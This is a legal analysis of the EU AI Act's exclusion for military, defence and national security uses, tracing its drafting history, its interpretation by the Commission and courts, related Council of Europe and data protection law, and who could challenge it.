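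## How the AI Act's military and national security exclusion was written

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include much of what courts have asked of automated analysis, such as accuracy testing, record-keeping and human oversight. An intelligence agency that screens messages with a language model purely for national security does not have to meet these requirements, because the Act excludes such uses. The exclusion in the European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not mention national security.

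### From one excluded purpose to three

The Commission's version of Article 2(3) was a single sentence excluding AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. A recital narrowed this to uses under the exclusive remit of the Common Foreign and Security Policy, the part of the treaties that covers joint missions and defence cooperation. Under this draft, an intelligence service that bought a facial recognition system could have avoided the Act only by showing that its work fell outside EU law altogether.

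Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, produced a compromise text that extended the exclusion to national security. It cited Article 4(2) TEU to justify this addition. For military systems, it argued that public international law was a more appropriate framework, especially where lethal force was involved.

France later became the most insistent defender of the wider exclusion. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the Member States' ambassadors. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, the French representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments backed France at a later meeting: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden.

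The Slovenian text had included national security in the exclusion a year earlier, so in November 2022 France was defending an existing proposal. The published extracts show France's determination but not its legal reasoning, and the French government did not answer the reporters' questions before publication. It gave fuller reasons in November 2023, in a related dispute over which practices the Act should ban. It wrote that the authorities must be able to search for violent extremists by visible signs of belief, such as a badge, and warned that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights played no role. These arguments concerned police powers within the Act, but they suggest that France was thinking about its AI industry as well as terrorism.

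The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament endorsed its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Parliament kept the Commission's sentence, which would have excluded only military systems.

| Text | Excluded purposes | Must the purpose be exclusive? | Does it expressly cover any type of entity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Yes | No |
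| Slovenian compromise, late 2021 | Military, national security | Yes | No |
| Council position, December 2022 | Military, defence, national security and anything else outside EU law | No | Yes |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Military | Yes | No |
| Final Act, 2024 | Military, defence, national security | Yes | Yes |

The three institutions began their last round of talks on 6 December 2023. Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators only reached the prohibited practices at six in the morning, after a night of talks. They struck an informal agreement on 9 December. A Parliament source said of national security, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

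The Parliament lost on other points, but the final text restored the word "exclusively", which the Council had dropped. The Council probably conceded it, since both the Commission and the Parliament had kept it.

### Article 2(3), phrase by phrase

The final version of Article 2 of the EU AI Act deals with national security in three subparagraphs. The first is a general reservation that, much like the GDPR's, excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act. It also leaves the Member States' competences concerning national security unaffected.

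The Act's reservation of Member States' national security competences may exempt very little by itself, because a competence is a power to act, and states must still respect EU law when they use the powers they have kept. The reservation extends to any entity that a Member State has "entrusted" with national security tasks, such as a contractor that runs an agency's servers. A company that looks for foreign spies on its own initiative has not been entrusted with such a task.

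The main exclusion is in the second subparagraph. It covers AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These are the activities that the AI Act regulates. A provider, meaning the company or authority responsible for a system, places it on the market by first making it available in the EU. It puts the system into service by supplying it for first use or by starting to use it itself. Under the Commission's draft, the exclusion had depended on what a system was developed for, which can be hard to establish years later.

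The phrase "where and in so far" allows a system to be partly excluded, so the Act can apply to a detective's use of a program but not to an intelligence officer's use of the same program.

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act suggests that each sale and each use of a system has to meet the "exclusively" test separately. Under the recital, a system sold for civilian or police work falls outside the Act when somebody uses it for national security. This counts against reading "exclusively" to mean that a system loses the exclusion for good as soon as anyone uses it for something else.

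Whether a sale qualifies for the exclusion depends largely on how the provider describes the system. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in the instructions, the advertising and the technical documentation. A company that advertises image-analysis software to both armies and customs offices gives it a mixed purpose. If the advertising and the manual mention only armies, the sale probably qualifies, even though customs officers would find the software just as useful.

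A single use can also have two purposes. For example, an analyst at Denmark's domestic intelligence service, which is part of the police, might search seized messages both for members of a terrorist cell and for the drug deals that finance it. That search is not exclusively for national security, so the Act should apply. The first sentence of recital 24 leaves out the word "exclusively", probably because it follows the Council's earlier wording. A government could cite that sentence in support of a broader exclusion, but a recital cannot widen the article it explains.

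The words "with or without modification" mean that the exclusion can cover a system that nobody built or adapted for security work. It can apply whether an army retrains a commercial image-recognition program on photographs of tanks or uses it unchanged. Without these words, someone could argue that an unaltered commercial product remained civilian whatever the army did with it.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private companies. This wording keeps the Court's distinction between states and companies out of the AI Act. The Council had tried to do the same in its draft ePrivacy Regulation.

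The third subparagraph concerns systems outside the EU. The Act normally applies to foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use a system under their own authority) if the system's output is used in the EU. An American agency that sent a European army an AI-generated analysis of satellite images could therefore have had duties under the Act. The subparagraph prevents this if the recipient uses the output exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

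A lawyer for the conservative EPP group in the Parliament objected that France could ask the Chinese government to take satellite pictures and sell France the data. The third subparagraph does cover output from any country. But France could already analyse such pictures at home under the second subparagraph, so the third mainly benefits the foreign supplier.

The foreign supplier is less clearly exempt if the army passes the analysis to the police for a smuggling case, because the use is then no longer exclusively military. Article 2(4) separately exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with European police under an international agreement, provided they adequately protect fundamental rights. A private company abroad would find it harder to rely on this exemption unless the foreign state had given it a specific task in that cooperation.

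### When an army's system goes to the police

Under Recital 24, the Act applies to a military system if anyone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily, such as civilian or humanitarian work, law enforcement or public security. The organisation that uses it for the new purpose must then make sure that the system complies with the Act, unless it already does.

The table applies the article and the recital to some common situations.

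| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must ensure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to armies | No | Nobody |
| A company sells one system to an army and a police force | Yes, to the product it sells | The company |
| An intelligence service uses a system sold for civilian work | Not to that use | The company, for the product it sells |
| A contractor runs a system for an intelligence service, only for national security | Not to that use | Nobody, for that use |
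| A police force borrows an army's system for a week | Yes, to the police use | The police force |

The police force in the last row might want to follow suspects' cars with a program borrowed from the army, which uses it to follow vehicles in drone footage. The manufacturer had no duty under the Act to document the training data or test the program for bias, so the police may not be able to get the information they need. Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* reports concerns that military systems may have learned from classified or operationally biased data. A system built only for military use will also not have gone through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

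The rule still seems sensible, because it was the police who decided to use the program on civilians. Article 25 of the Act may also support it. Under that article, an organisation that changes the purpose of an existing system in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A police force that repurposed the drone program could therefore have to do much of the work normally expected of a manufacturer. If it cannot obtain the necessary documents, it should not use the program.

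For now, the consequences are more limited. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements for most high-risk uses, including those in law enforcement, to 2 December 2027. Until then, the main difference for a police force is that it is subject to the Act's bans on certain practices, which have applied since February 2025.

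The omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It did not change Article 2(3), so the exclusion also applies to these bans. An intelligence service that fabricated intimate images to blackmail a foreign official would not infringe the AI Act, although it might well break other laws.

### The Commission's reading

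The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the Commission understands the exclusion. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They came out on 4 February 2025 and have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

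In the Commission's view, the exclusion depends on the purpose or use of the system, regardless of who operates it. If an intelligence agency hires a private company to gather intelligence by identifying faces in a crowd in real time, the Act does not apply to that use. But a company that offers the same technology for both policing and national security is the provider of a dual-use system and must ensure that the system complies with the Act.

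The difference is large for real-time facial recognition. Police may use it in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and report each use afterwards. They usually also need prior approval from a judge or independent authority. An intelligence service that uses the same technology in public places for national security has none of these duties under the Act.

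The guidelines limit what governments can call national security by adopting the Court's definition from *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerns threats to the basic structures of a country. Road safety and the administration of justice are given as examples that do not qualify. The guidelines also treat the work of EU agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex, as covered by the Act.

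The guidelines overstate the case law on one point. They quote the Court's formula without the words "the mere fact that", which makes it seem that no national security measure can make EU law inapplicable. The Court said only that a security purpose is not enough by itself to do that. Taken literally, the shortened version would leave Article 2(3) with almost no effect.

Terrorism is the hardest case, because the Court counts it as a threat to national security, but preventing it is also police work under the Act. The European Commission says the Act applies whenever the police use AI to prevent, detect or investigate crime or to protect public security. The Act's structure supports this, because its detailed conditions for using facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack would have little purpose if every counter-terrorism operation were excluded. The Court reasoned similarly when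 it held that the ePrivacy Directive covered data retention for national security.

Policing a demonstration is normally a matter of public security, and an officer's belief that national security is at stake does not change the purpose of the operation. Maggiore and colleagues therefore overstate the exclusion's reach when they write that police with national security concerns could now freely direct AI surveillance at climate demonstrations. In practice, though, someone has to challenge the officer's claim. Until a case reaches the Court of Justice, as Vogiatzoglou points out, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the exclusion's limits, and countries may do so very differently.

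### The Council of Europe's AI convention

While the EU was finishing the AI Act, the Council of Europe, which includes the Strasbourg court, was negotiating a treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires states to protect these values when they use AI. Unlike the AI Act, it treats defence differently from national security.

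Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention excludes matters of national defence, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from its work. The exemption for national security is weaker. A state need not apply the convention when it uses AI to protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it acts consistently with international law, including its human rights obligations, and respects democratic institutions.

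That condition makes the national security clause look a little like a derogation, but it is less demanding than the derogations in EU data protection law. A state does not have to show that it was necessary or proportionate not to apply the AI convention, and the convention has no court of its own. Vogiatzoglou considers the exemption particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. The AI convention's explanatory report lists the European Convention among the obligations that continue to apply, so for European states the condition mostly repeats their existing duties.

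The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and several other countries signed the AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The treaty required five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

### Competence, secrecy and the law of war

Recital 24 of the AI Act gives separate reasons for excluding defence and national security. For defence, it cites Article 4(2) TEU and the special character of national and EU defence policy. That policy is subject to public international law, which the recital therefore describes as the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities.

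This argument is reasonable for weapons. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons. The AI Act mainly regulates products on a market, and its procedures were not meant to decide whether a missile strike is lawful.

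The argument is weaker for military work away from the battlefield. ECNL asked whether a force on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would be acting for a "military purpose" if it used facial and emotion recognition on the local population. It proposed excluding only "operations having military or defence implications", which is closer to the treaties' wording. The legislators added the word "defence" but defined neither "military" nor "defence". Recital 24 does treat humanitarian work as a purpose outside the exclusion, so a system for registering refugees at an aid station should have to comply with the Act, even if soldiers operate it.

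The recital justifies the national security exclusion by citing the member states' sole responsibility for national security under Article 4(2) TEU, the operational needs of security work and the national rules that apply to it. It cites a body of international law that could take the Act's place for defence, but not for national security.

The operational needs mainly concern secrecy. To comply with the high-risk requirements, an intelligence service would have to document how its system works, what data it was trained on and where it fails, and let an outside authority check that documentation. A hostile service could learn a great deal from it, and foreign partners might stop sharing data that could end up in it.

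Police forces also have secrets, but the Act still applies to them, with some allowances. For example, they can register sensitive systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and in urgent cases they can start using a system before its assessment is complete. The legislators could have written similar rules for intelligence services, perhaps with a security-cleared national supervisor. This would have dealt with much of the secrecy problem, but it would not have satisfied governments that reject any EU role in their intelligence services' work.

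ECNL disputed that the Act would give the EU such a role. It argued that the Act sets basic product standards for accuracy, robustness and security, and leaves each state free to choose its security policy. Excluding security agencies would let them use unreliable systems in work where mistakes do the most harm. An agency has its own reasons to want an accurate system, but it may care more about missed plots than about false alarms, which mainly harm innocent people.

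ECNL also doubted that anyone could identify a national security system in advance. It gave the example of Pegasus, phone spyware that was nominally a national security tool but that police allegedly also used and abused. It argued that developers will not build one program for investigating organised drug crime and another for a bomb threat. The final text partly addresses this by making the exclusion depend on each use of a system, but it relies on agencies to notice when a security investigation has turned into a criminal one.

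ECNL wanted every exemption for national security to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and to leave intact any EU law that already applied to the activity. In effect, it was asking for a derogation instead of a blanket exclusion. European Digital Rights, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several other groups supported the proposal.

They did not get it. After the Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, ECNL criticised the exclusion as a "blanket exemption" that governments could use to introduce otherwise prohibited systems such as mass biometric surveillance. Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* also quotes Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, who called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the Parliament, had sought a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance and was disappointed too, but said that without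 the Act there would be no instrument for holding the AI industry accountable.

Commercial pressure may limit the exclusion's effect. Vogiatzoglou notes that security agencies often lack the money and expertise to develop AI without industry. A supplier with both police and intelligence customers might not find it profitable to maintain a separate version that takes advantage of the exclusion, and could more easily sell the compliant version to both. An intelligence service could still use that version in ways the Act forbids the police, because the exclusion covers the service's use even when the product complies.

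Lawyers also disagree about how much protection other law provides. The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that the exclusion would matter little in practice, because a use that the Act does not forbid may still violate a national constitution. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussels, replied in effect that national oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Ekker is right that the exclusion does not make any form of surveillance lawful, but a constitutional challenge usually comes after an agency has started using a system, whereas the Act's high-risk requirements are meant to find faults before anyone uses it.

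## Could the courts' reasoning reach AI used in defence and intelligence?

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on Article 2(3) of the AI Act, so it is uncertain how far its case law on other security clauses would carry over. People who ask this question also tend to have different outcomes in mind. Suppose an intelligence service buys a program that recognises faces in a crowd, and a campaign group wants EU law to apply to it. The Court could declare the exclusion in Article 2(3) invalid. It could keep the exclusion but read it narrowly, and find, for example, that the program does not qualify because the service also runs it for the police. Or it could accept that the Act does not apply and hold that a different law does, such as the GDPR.

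Declaring the exclusion invalid would bring every army and intelligence service in the EU under the Act, unless legislators replaced the clause. A narrow reading would bring only particular sales or uses under the Act, but the Act's rules for those would apply in full. Applying another law, such as the GDPR, would leave the exclusion unchanged. The GDPR protects the people whose faces the program scans, but it does not require the manufacturer to put the program through a conformity assessment.

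### The argument for extending the case law

The Court reads exceptions to EU law strictly, and has done so with exclusions as well as derogations. A judge who doubts whether Article 2(3) covers a particular use of AI should therefore favour applying the Act.

The government cannot remove the doubt just by calling the system a national security tool. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou explain that a state relying on national security must prove its claim "to the requisite legal standard". They cite a 2020 judgment against Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had refused to take in asylum seekers from Italy and Greece. The three governments had invoked security in general terms, but the Court required specific evidence about individual applicants. The same requirement could apply to a ministry that declares a whole AI platform secret without saying what each part does.

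Since 2020 the Court of Justice has also had its own definition of national security, so a program that looks for tax fraud would not qualify just because a minister said it did. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou mention a study, written for the European Parliament's committee on the phone spyware Pegasus, which argued that what counts as an activity of the state is a question of EU law. On that view, the Court makes the final decision.

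The word "exclusively" also helps, because whether a system is used exclusively for national security is a question of fact. Contracts, user accounts and access logs show who uses the system and for what. If the logs show detectives running searches about burglaries, its use is not exclusively for national security, however it is described in the contract.

Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing that the Court decided in *La Quadrature du Net* that only purely governmental activity can escape EU law on national security grounds, and that Article 2(3) disregards this by also excluding private companies. She treats the Court's case law as part of EU primary law, the treaties and principles that override ordinary legislation in a conflict. If she is right, the Court could refuse to apply the part of the exclusion that covers companies, even if its wording is clear.

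Writing with Tzanou, she is more cautious. They suggest that the surveillance rulings rest mainly on the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection, and that the legislators must respect the rulings insofar as the Charter applies.

### The argument against

The 2020 judgments interpreted the ePrivacy Directive, which does not mention who carries out the excluded activities. The AI Act's exclusion, however, expressly covers any type of entity, and the Court accepted in paragraph 101 of *La Quadrature du Net* that a broadly worded exclusion can reach private companies. A government lawyer could fairly argue that the legislators relied on the Court's reasoning when they worded the AI Act's exclusion.

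The EU is also free to decide how much it regulates. No treaty article required it to pass a law on AI, and it could have passed one covering only toys or medical devices. Article 2(3) leaves intelligence services under roughly the same rules as before the Act. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the single market, and a system an army builds for itself has little to do with that market.

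The Charter does not obviously help, because it applies to a Member State only where EU law already applies, and Article 51(2) prevents it from extending the scope of EU law. Using the Charter to bring an intelligence service's AI within EU law would therefore be circular.

Governments are in an even stronger position on defence. In *B. K.*, the Slovenian soldier's case, the Court refused to review which military operations a state carries out. Choosing targets is much closer to that decision than setting an army mechanic's working hours is.

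### Which steps hold

Vogiatzoglou's argument about rank is the weakest step in the case for extending the Court's reasoning to defence and intelligence AI, because the Court's rulings do not all have the same rank. Only a treaty change can undo the Court's interpretation of a treaty, but legislators can depart from its interpretation of a directive by writing a different rule in the next law. The Court was interpreting the treaty when it held that the "mere fact" of a security purpose does not displace EU law. It drew the distinction between states and companies mostly from the wording and structure of the ePrivacy Directive, so legislators were free to leave that distinction out of the AI Act.

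The formula does not fill the gap either, because it helps only where an EU rule covers the activity, and Article 2(3) excludes national security from the Act.

However, the case against extension understates the Charter's reach. The Charter always binds the EU's legislators, so the Court can review the Act itself even where it cannot review what an intelligence service does. It struck down the Data Retention Directive on that basis in 2014. But that directive required companies to store everyone's phone records, whereas Article 2(3) imposes no obligation, so a claimant would have to show that the legislators breached the Charter by leaving something out.

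The insurance case *Test-Achats* (2011) is a loose precedent. An EU directive prohibited insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let states keep an exception with no end date. The Court struck down the exception, holding that legislators could choose when to act against discrimination but had to act coherently once they did. A campaign group could argue that a law meant to protect fundamental rights from AI is incoherent if it leaves out some of the most intrusive uses.

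That argument would probably fail. The insurance exception allowed the discrimination that the directive was meant to end, while the treaty itself gives a reason to treat national security separately. Also, the Court can remove part of a law only if that leaves the substance of the rest unchanged. Several governments had insisted on the exclusion during the negotiations, and an AI Act that applied to armies would be a substantially different law.

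A narrow reading is much more promising. The Court has already narrowed other security clauses by interpreting them strictly, applying its own definition of national security and examining the facts closely, and nothing in Article 2(3) prevents it from doing so again. But strict interpretation helps only where the text is unclear, and the words "regardless of the type of entity" leave very little doubt that the exemption covers private companies.

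The EU definition also covers only national security. The Act does not define "military" or "defence", so a government whose national security claim failed could claim a military or defence purpose instead. In its ruling on Italy's helicopters, the Court considered whether a product was intended for specifically military purposes. That test would need some adapting because Article 2(3) also covers ordinary software that an army uses unmodified. A sensible test would be based on the task the AI is used for. Planning an air strike is a military purpose, but sorting job applications for the defence ministry's canteen is hard to describe as one.

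Campaigners might also regret it if EU law fully covered intelligence services' AI. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou point out that bringing national security surveillance within EU law had a drawback, because the Court then had to say when mass surveillance was lawful, and it allowed some. If the judges applied the Charter to such AI, they might likewise approve uses that no EU court has approved so far.

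### Four systems under each body of law

The AI Act is only one of the laws that could apply to a security system. The table compares four systems, on the assumption that the agency in the first one did not get its data from companies.

| System | AI Act | EU data protection and ePrivacy law | Charter | European Convention on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency builds a model and trains it on its own intercepts | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
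| A company develops a targeting tool and sells it only to an army | Does not apply | Probably covers the company's use of personal data, but not the army's operations | Relevant only to the company's data processing | Applies, but its reach in fighting abroad is disputed |
| A telecom operator runs a classifier on its traffic, on government orders, only for national security | Does not apply to that use | Applies | Applies | Applies |
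| An intelligence service lends a tool to the police for a criminal investigation | Applies to the police use | The directive on police data applies | Applies | Applies |

**The agency's own model.** EU law applies least to this system, because the agency collects the messages, trains the model and uses it without any company's help. Vogiatzoglou would apply EU data protection law if an internet provider had first collected the data. EU law covers the provider when it hands the data over, but it is less clear that it still applies once the agency has the data. The Court made no exception for data from companies when it described the GDPR's exclusion in the Latvian penalty points case. But if the agency had obtained data through an unlawful order to a provider, a judge could still rule against the order, and the agency might have to remove that data from its training set.

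The Convention applies, but the safeguards in *Big Brother Watch* are poorly suited to training AI models. They were designed for an agency that selects some messages, reads them, and later deletes them. To train a model, an agency may use millions of messages that matched no selector and that no analyst opened. The model may also be able to reproduce parts of them after the agency has deleted the originals.

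The Strasbourg court would have to decide whether training a model on intercepted messages needs its own justification. It probably does, since the court holds that private life is at stake at every stage of bulk interception. It is much harder to predict whether deleting the messages would be enough, or whether giving the model to a foreign partner would count as sharing the messages.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts both the sale of the targeting tool to the army and the army's use of it. The manufacturer may still have to comply with the GDPR while it develops the tool, because the Court has limited that law's security exclusion to state authorities. If so, it would need a lawful basis for training the tool on photographs of identifiable people, even though the AI Act would not require it to test the tool. The GDPR covers companies established in the EU wherever the people in the photographs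 live, so Vogiatzoglou's claim that systems processing the data of people outside the EU escape EU data protection law is too broad.

She also notes that AI projects with EU research funding, including those paid for by the European Defence Fund, have to comply with EU law. The fund's rules exclude lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against people. These conditions affect only manufacturers that seek the funding.

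The Convention protects the right to life, but a state is responsible only for what happens within its jurisdiction. In 2021 the Strasbourg court held that most of Russia's conduct during the active fighting of its 2008 war with Georgia fell outside Russia's jurisdiction. In 2025, however, the court held Russia responsible for military attacks in Ukraine. A European army can no longer assume that the court cannot review its strikes abroad, although most of the rules would still come from the law of armed conflict.

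The AI Act's exclusion matters least for the telecom operator's classifier. The operator has no duties under the Act for this use, but the ePrivacy Directive applies because the government has ordered a communications provider to process data. The conditions that the Court set for France's intelligence algorithms therefore apply too, whether or not the program is called AI. The public still loses the work that the Act would have required of the manufacturer before the operator switched the classifier on.

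Those conditions were written for traffic and location data. A classifier that reads the messages themselves would be harder to justify. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about Facebook users' data in the United States, the Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, which no security aim can justify. The government could reply that no official sees a message unless the classifier flags it. That is a real difference from *Schrems*, but the Court did not accept a similar point about the French algorithms. It treated the screening of everyone's records as an interference in itself.

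Police who borrow an AI tool from an intelligence service have to comply with the AI Act and with the EU directive on police data, which also restricts fully automated decisions. A less obvious problem arises if the service trained the tool on phone records that operators had kept because of a terrorist threat. The Court of Justice has refused to let police use such records to investigate serious crime, and borrowing the tool might give them much of the same information.

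The service could answer that the tool contains patterns, not records. This is fairly convincing if training has only made the tool better at transcribing a dialect, but unconvincing if a detective can type in a suspect's name and get a list of the people that suspect used to call.

### Who could bring a case

The people with the best reason to complain about a security system usually do not know it exists. The Strasbourg court therefore lets some applicants challenge a surveillance law without proving that anyone used it against them. EU law depends mostly on national courts, which have their own rules about who may sue, but those rules must not make EU rights impossible to enforce in practice.

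A criminal defendant may be in the best position to bring a challenge, because prosecutors have to produce evidence. G.D., the Irish murderer whose case limited data retention, could challenge his phone records because the prosecution had used them at his trial. If the police used an AI tool borrowed from an intelligence service to find a suspect, the defendant could ask whether the police had complied with the AI Act, and the trial court could then ask the Court of Justice what "exclusively" means in the Act. But the defence may never learn of the tool if the police use it only for a first lead and then build the case from witnesses and fingerprints.

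A person could also complain to the national authority that enforces the AI Act. The authority might refuse to examine the complaint on the ground that Article 2(3) puts the system beyond its powers, much as Austria's data protection authority refused to examine a complaint from the undercover officer WK. WK won a court challenge to that refusal, but a similar challenge would be harder under the AI Act. The GDPR gives people an express right to sue an authority over how it handles their complaint, whereas the AI Act mainly requires the authority to take complaints into account. A complainant would therefore have to rely more on national administrative law.

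Data protection law can help people even when the authorities won't let them see their files. Agence Europe's *Processing of personal data, EU Court of Justice clarifies rules* describes the case of a Belgian man who needed a clearance for work. The national security authority refused it because he had taken part in demonstrations. When people cannot see police data about themselves, they can ask a supervisory authority to check it. The Court of Justice ruled in November 2023 that the supervisory authority's decision is legally binding, so the person must be able to challenge it before a judge. This could help someone who suspects that a police AI system has flagged them, but it would help less against an intelligence service whose files are outside EU law.

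Secrecy is less of an obstacle for companies, at least when the case concerns their own products. A manufacturer facing a fine under the AI Act might argue that it had sold its system only for national security, and the court would have to examine the sales. A rival that had paid to comply with the Act might sue, claiming that the manufacturer's system was not exempt. The Commission could also sue a state that treated ordinary police systems as national security tools, but it would need evidence, and nobody can force it to bring the case.

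It is too late to ask the Court to annul Article 2(3) directly. Article 263 TFEU allows two months from publication, and even with the extra days under the Court's procedural rules, the period for the AI Act ended in early October 2024. Even within that period, a campaign group would have had to show that the Act concerned it directly and individually. Governments and the main EU institutions do not have to show this, but governments had demanded the exclusion, and the Parliament had voted for the Act.

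The Court of Justice can still review the exclusion's validity through a national case, where no such deadline applies. Only the Court can declare an EU law invalid, so a national judge who doubts that the exclusion is valid cannot set it aside. The judge can refer the question to the Court, but only if the outcome of the national case depends on the answer.

### The data protection supervisor's failed challenge to the Europol law

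On 17 November 2026, in *EDPS v Parliament and Council*, the Court of Justice ruled out challenges by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) to laws that weaken oversight. The EDPS otherwise seems well placed to bring them, since it is independent, knows the systems and does not have to prove that anyone spied on it. The case was about policing, but it matters for any supervisor that might want to contest a security exclusion.

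According to the *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 8 May 2025*, the dispute began with large datasets that Europol, the EU's police agency, had received. It had kept some without establishing which categories of people they covered, such as suspects or witnesses. The EDPS admonished Europol in September 2020. On 3 January 2022 it gave the agency twelve months to sort the data it already held and six months to sort each new delivery. Europol had to erase any data it had not sorted by these deadlines.

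The EU's legislators were already revising Europol's founding regulation when the order was issued. Three weeks later, a Council document cited the order as a reason to adopt the revision quickly, and on 1 February the negotiators added two transitional articles. These gave Europol eighteen months, with a possible extension, to sort the data it held when the new law took effect in June 2022. They also let it use some unsorted data to support current criminal investigations.

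The EDPS asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the two articles. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, it argued that they retroactively legalised what it had ordered Europol to stop and in practice cancelled its decision. In September 2023 the General Court dismissed the case without ruling on that argument. The treaty does not list the EDPS among the institutions that can always challenge EU laws, so it had to show, like any company or individual, that the articles concerned it directly. The General Court found that they did not, because they changed the rules the EDPS enforced but not its powers.

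Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona agreed that the EDPS had no automatic right to sue, but thought it met the ordinary conditions in this case. He called the articles a "tailored" response to one decision, which had become final because Europol had not contested it. The Parliament objected that the EDPS would become a privileged applicant if every change to the rules it applied counted as concerning it directly. That objection is reasonable for ordinary amendments, but his proposal covered only laws that deliberately neutralise a supervisor's existing decision.

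The Court of Justice did not follow him. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, reports that the judges found no direct effect on the EDPS's own legal position because it had formally lost no powers. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, adds that they pointed to the EDPS's limited mandate as a body that is not a constitutional organ of the EU. Alexandersson also reports that the Court did not decide whether the amendment was lawful or whether Europol's use of the data respected fundamental rights.

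The Swedish headline's claim that the ruling makes the EDPS meaningless is an exaggeration. The EDPS can still inspect Europol and give it orders under the new rules. People whose data Europol holds can also sue themselves. Courthouse News reports that two people who sued Europol and the EU's judicial agency, Eurojust, lost on the substance of their claims, not because they had no right to bring them. But the EDPS already knew that an agency had people's data, while those people have to find out before they can sue.

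The Court was more generous in *WhatsApp Ireland*. De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges* explains that a decision by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, led to a 225 million euro fine for WhatsApp. The General Court had ruled that the decision did not concern the company directly, but the Court of Justice opened the way for direct challenges to such decisions. Unlike a company facing a fine, a supervisor whose order has become useless apparently cannot point to a change in its legal position if its formal powers stay the same.

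The EDPS also enforces the AI Act within the EU's own institutions. After this ruling, it would have little prospect of challenging an exclusion from the Act, because an exclusion only sets the limits of its task. The Europol affair also suggests that a narrow reading of Article 2(3) might not last. If a supervisor persuaded a court to adopt one, the legislators could respond by widening the exclusion, and the supervisor could not ask the EU courts to annul the change.

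### What a person must learn about an AI system's finding

EU law may govern a decision that relies on an intelligence service's AI system even if the AI Act does not cover the system itself. Suppose the service's model identifies a man as a probable courier for an armed group, and the immigration authority then refuses him a residence permit. If he has a right of residence under EU law, for example as the father of a dependent child who is an EU citizen, he must be told the essence of the grounds for the refusal. The Court of Justice attached this duty to the decision, so it should apply whether the accusation came from an informant or an AI system.

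Telling him that "automated analysis indicates a security risk" would not be enough, because he could not answer it, just as the people in Hungary could not answer a single sentence naming an offence. He also could not dispute a score of 0.93 without knowing what produced it. But he could answer a statement that his phone had repeatedly been in the same building as the phones of two members of the group in the spring of 2025. He might reply that all three worked in the same warehouse.

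A 2025 ruling on commercial credit scoring gives some idea of how to explain an automated result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated assessment. The Court held that a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation, and suggested telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not bind an intelligence service, but the method could work in a security case. The authority could tell the man that the model would not have flagged him without the meetings in that building, and still not reveal how the model works.

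The rules from *ZZ*, the case of a man whom the United Kingdom excluded on secret evidence, assume that the authorities know their reasons and want to hide them. Authorities that rely on an opaque model may not know their reasons. Security cannot justify withholding a reason that the service itself cannot state, so the most natural application of *ZZ* is that the judge should decide the case without the model's finding. A service could avoid this by treating the finding as a lead and looking for its own evidence. The grounds would then be the facts that its officers had confirmed, and the person concerned could learn the essence of those facts in the usual way.

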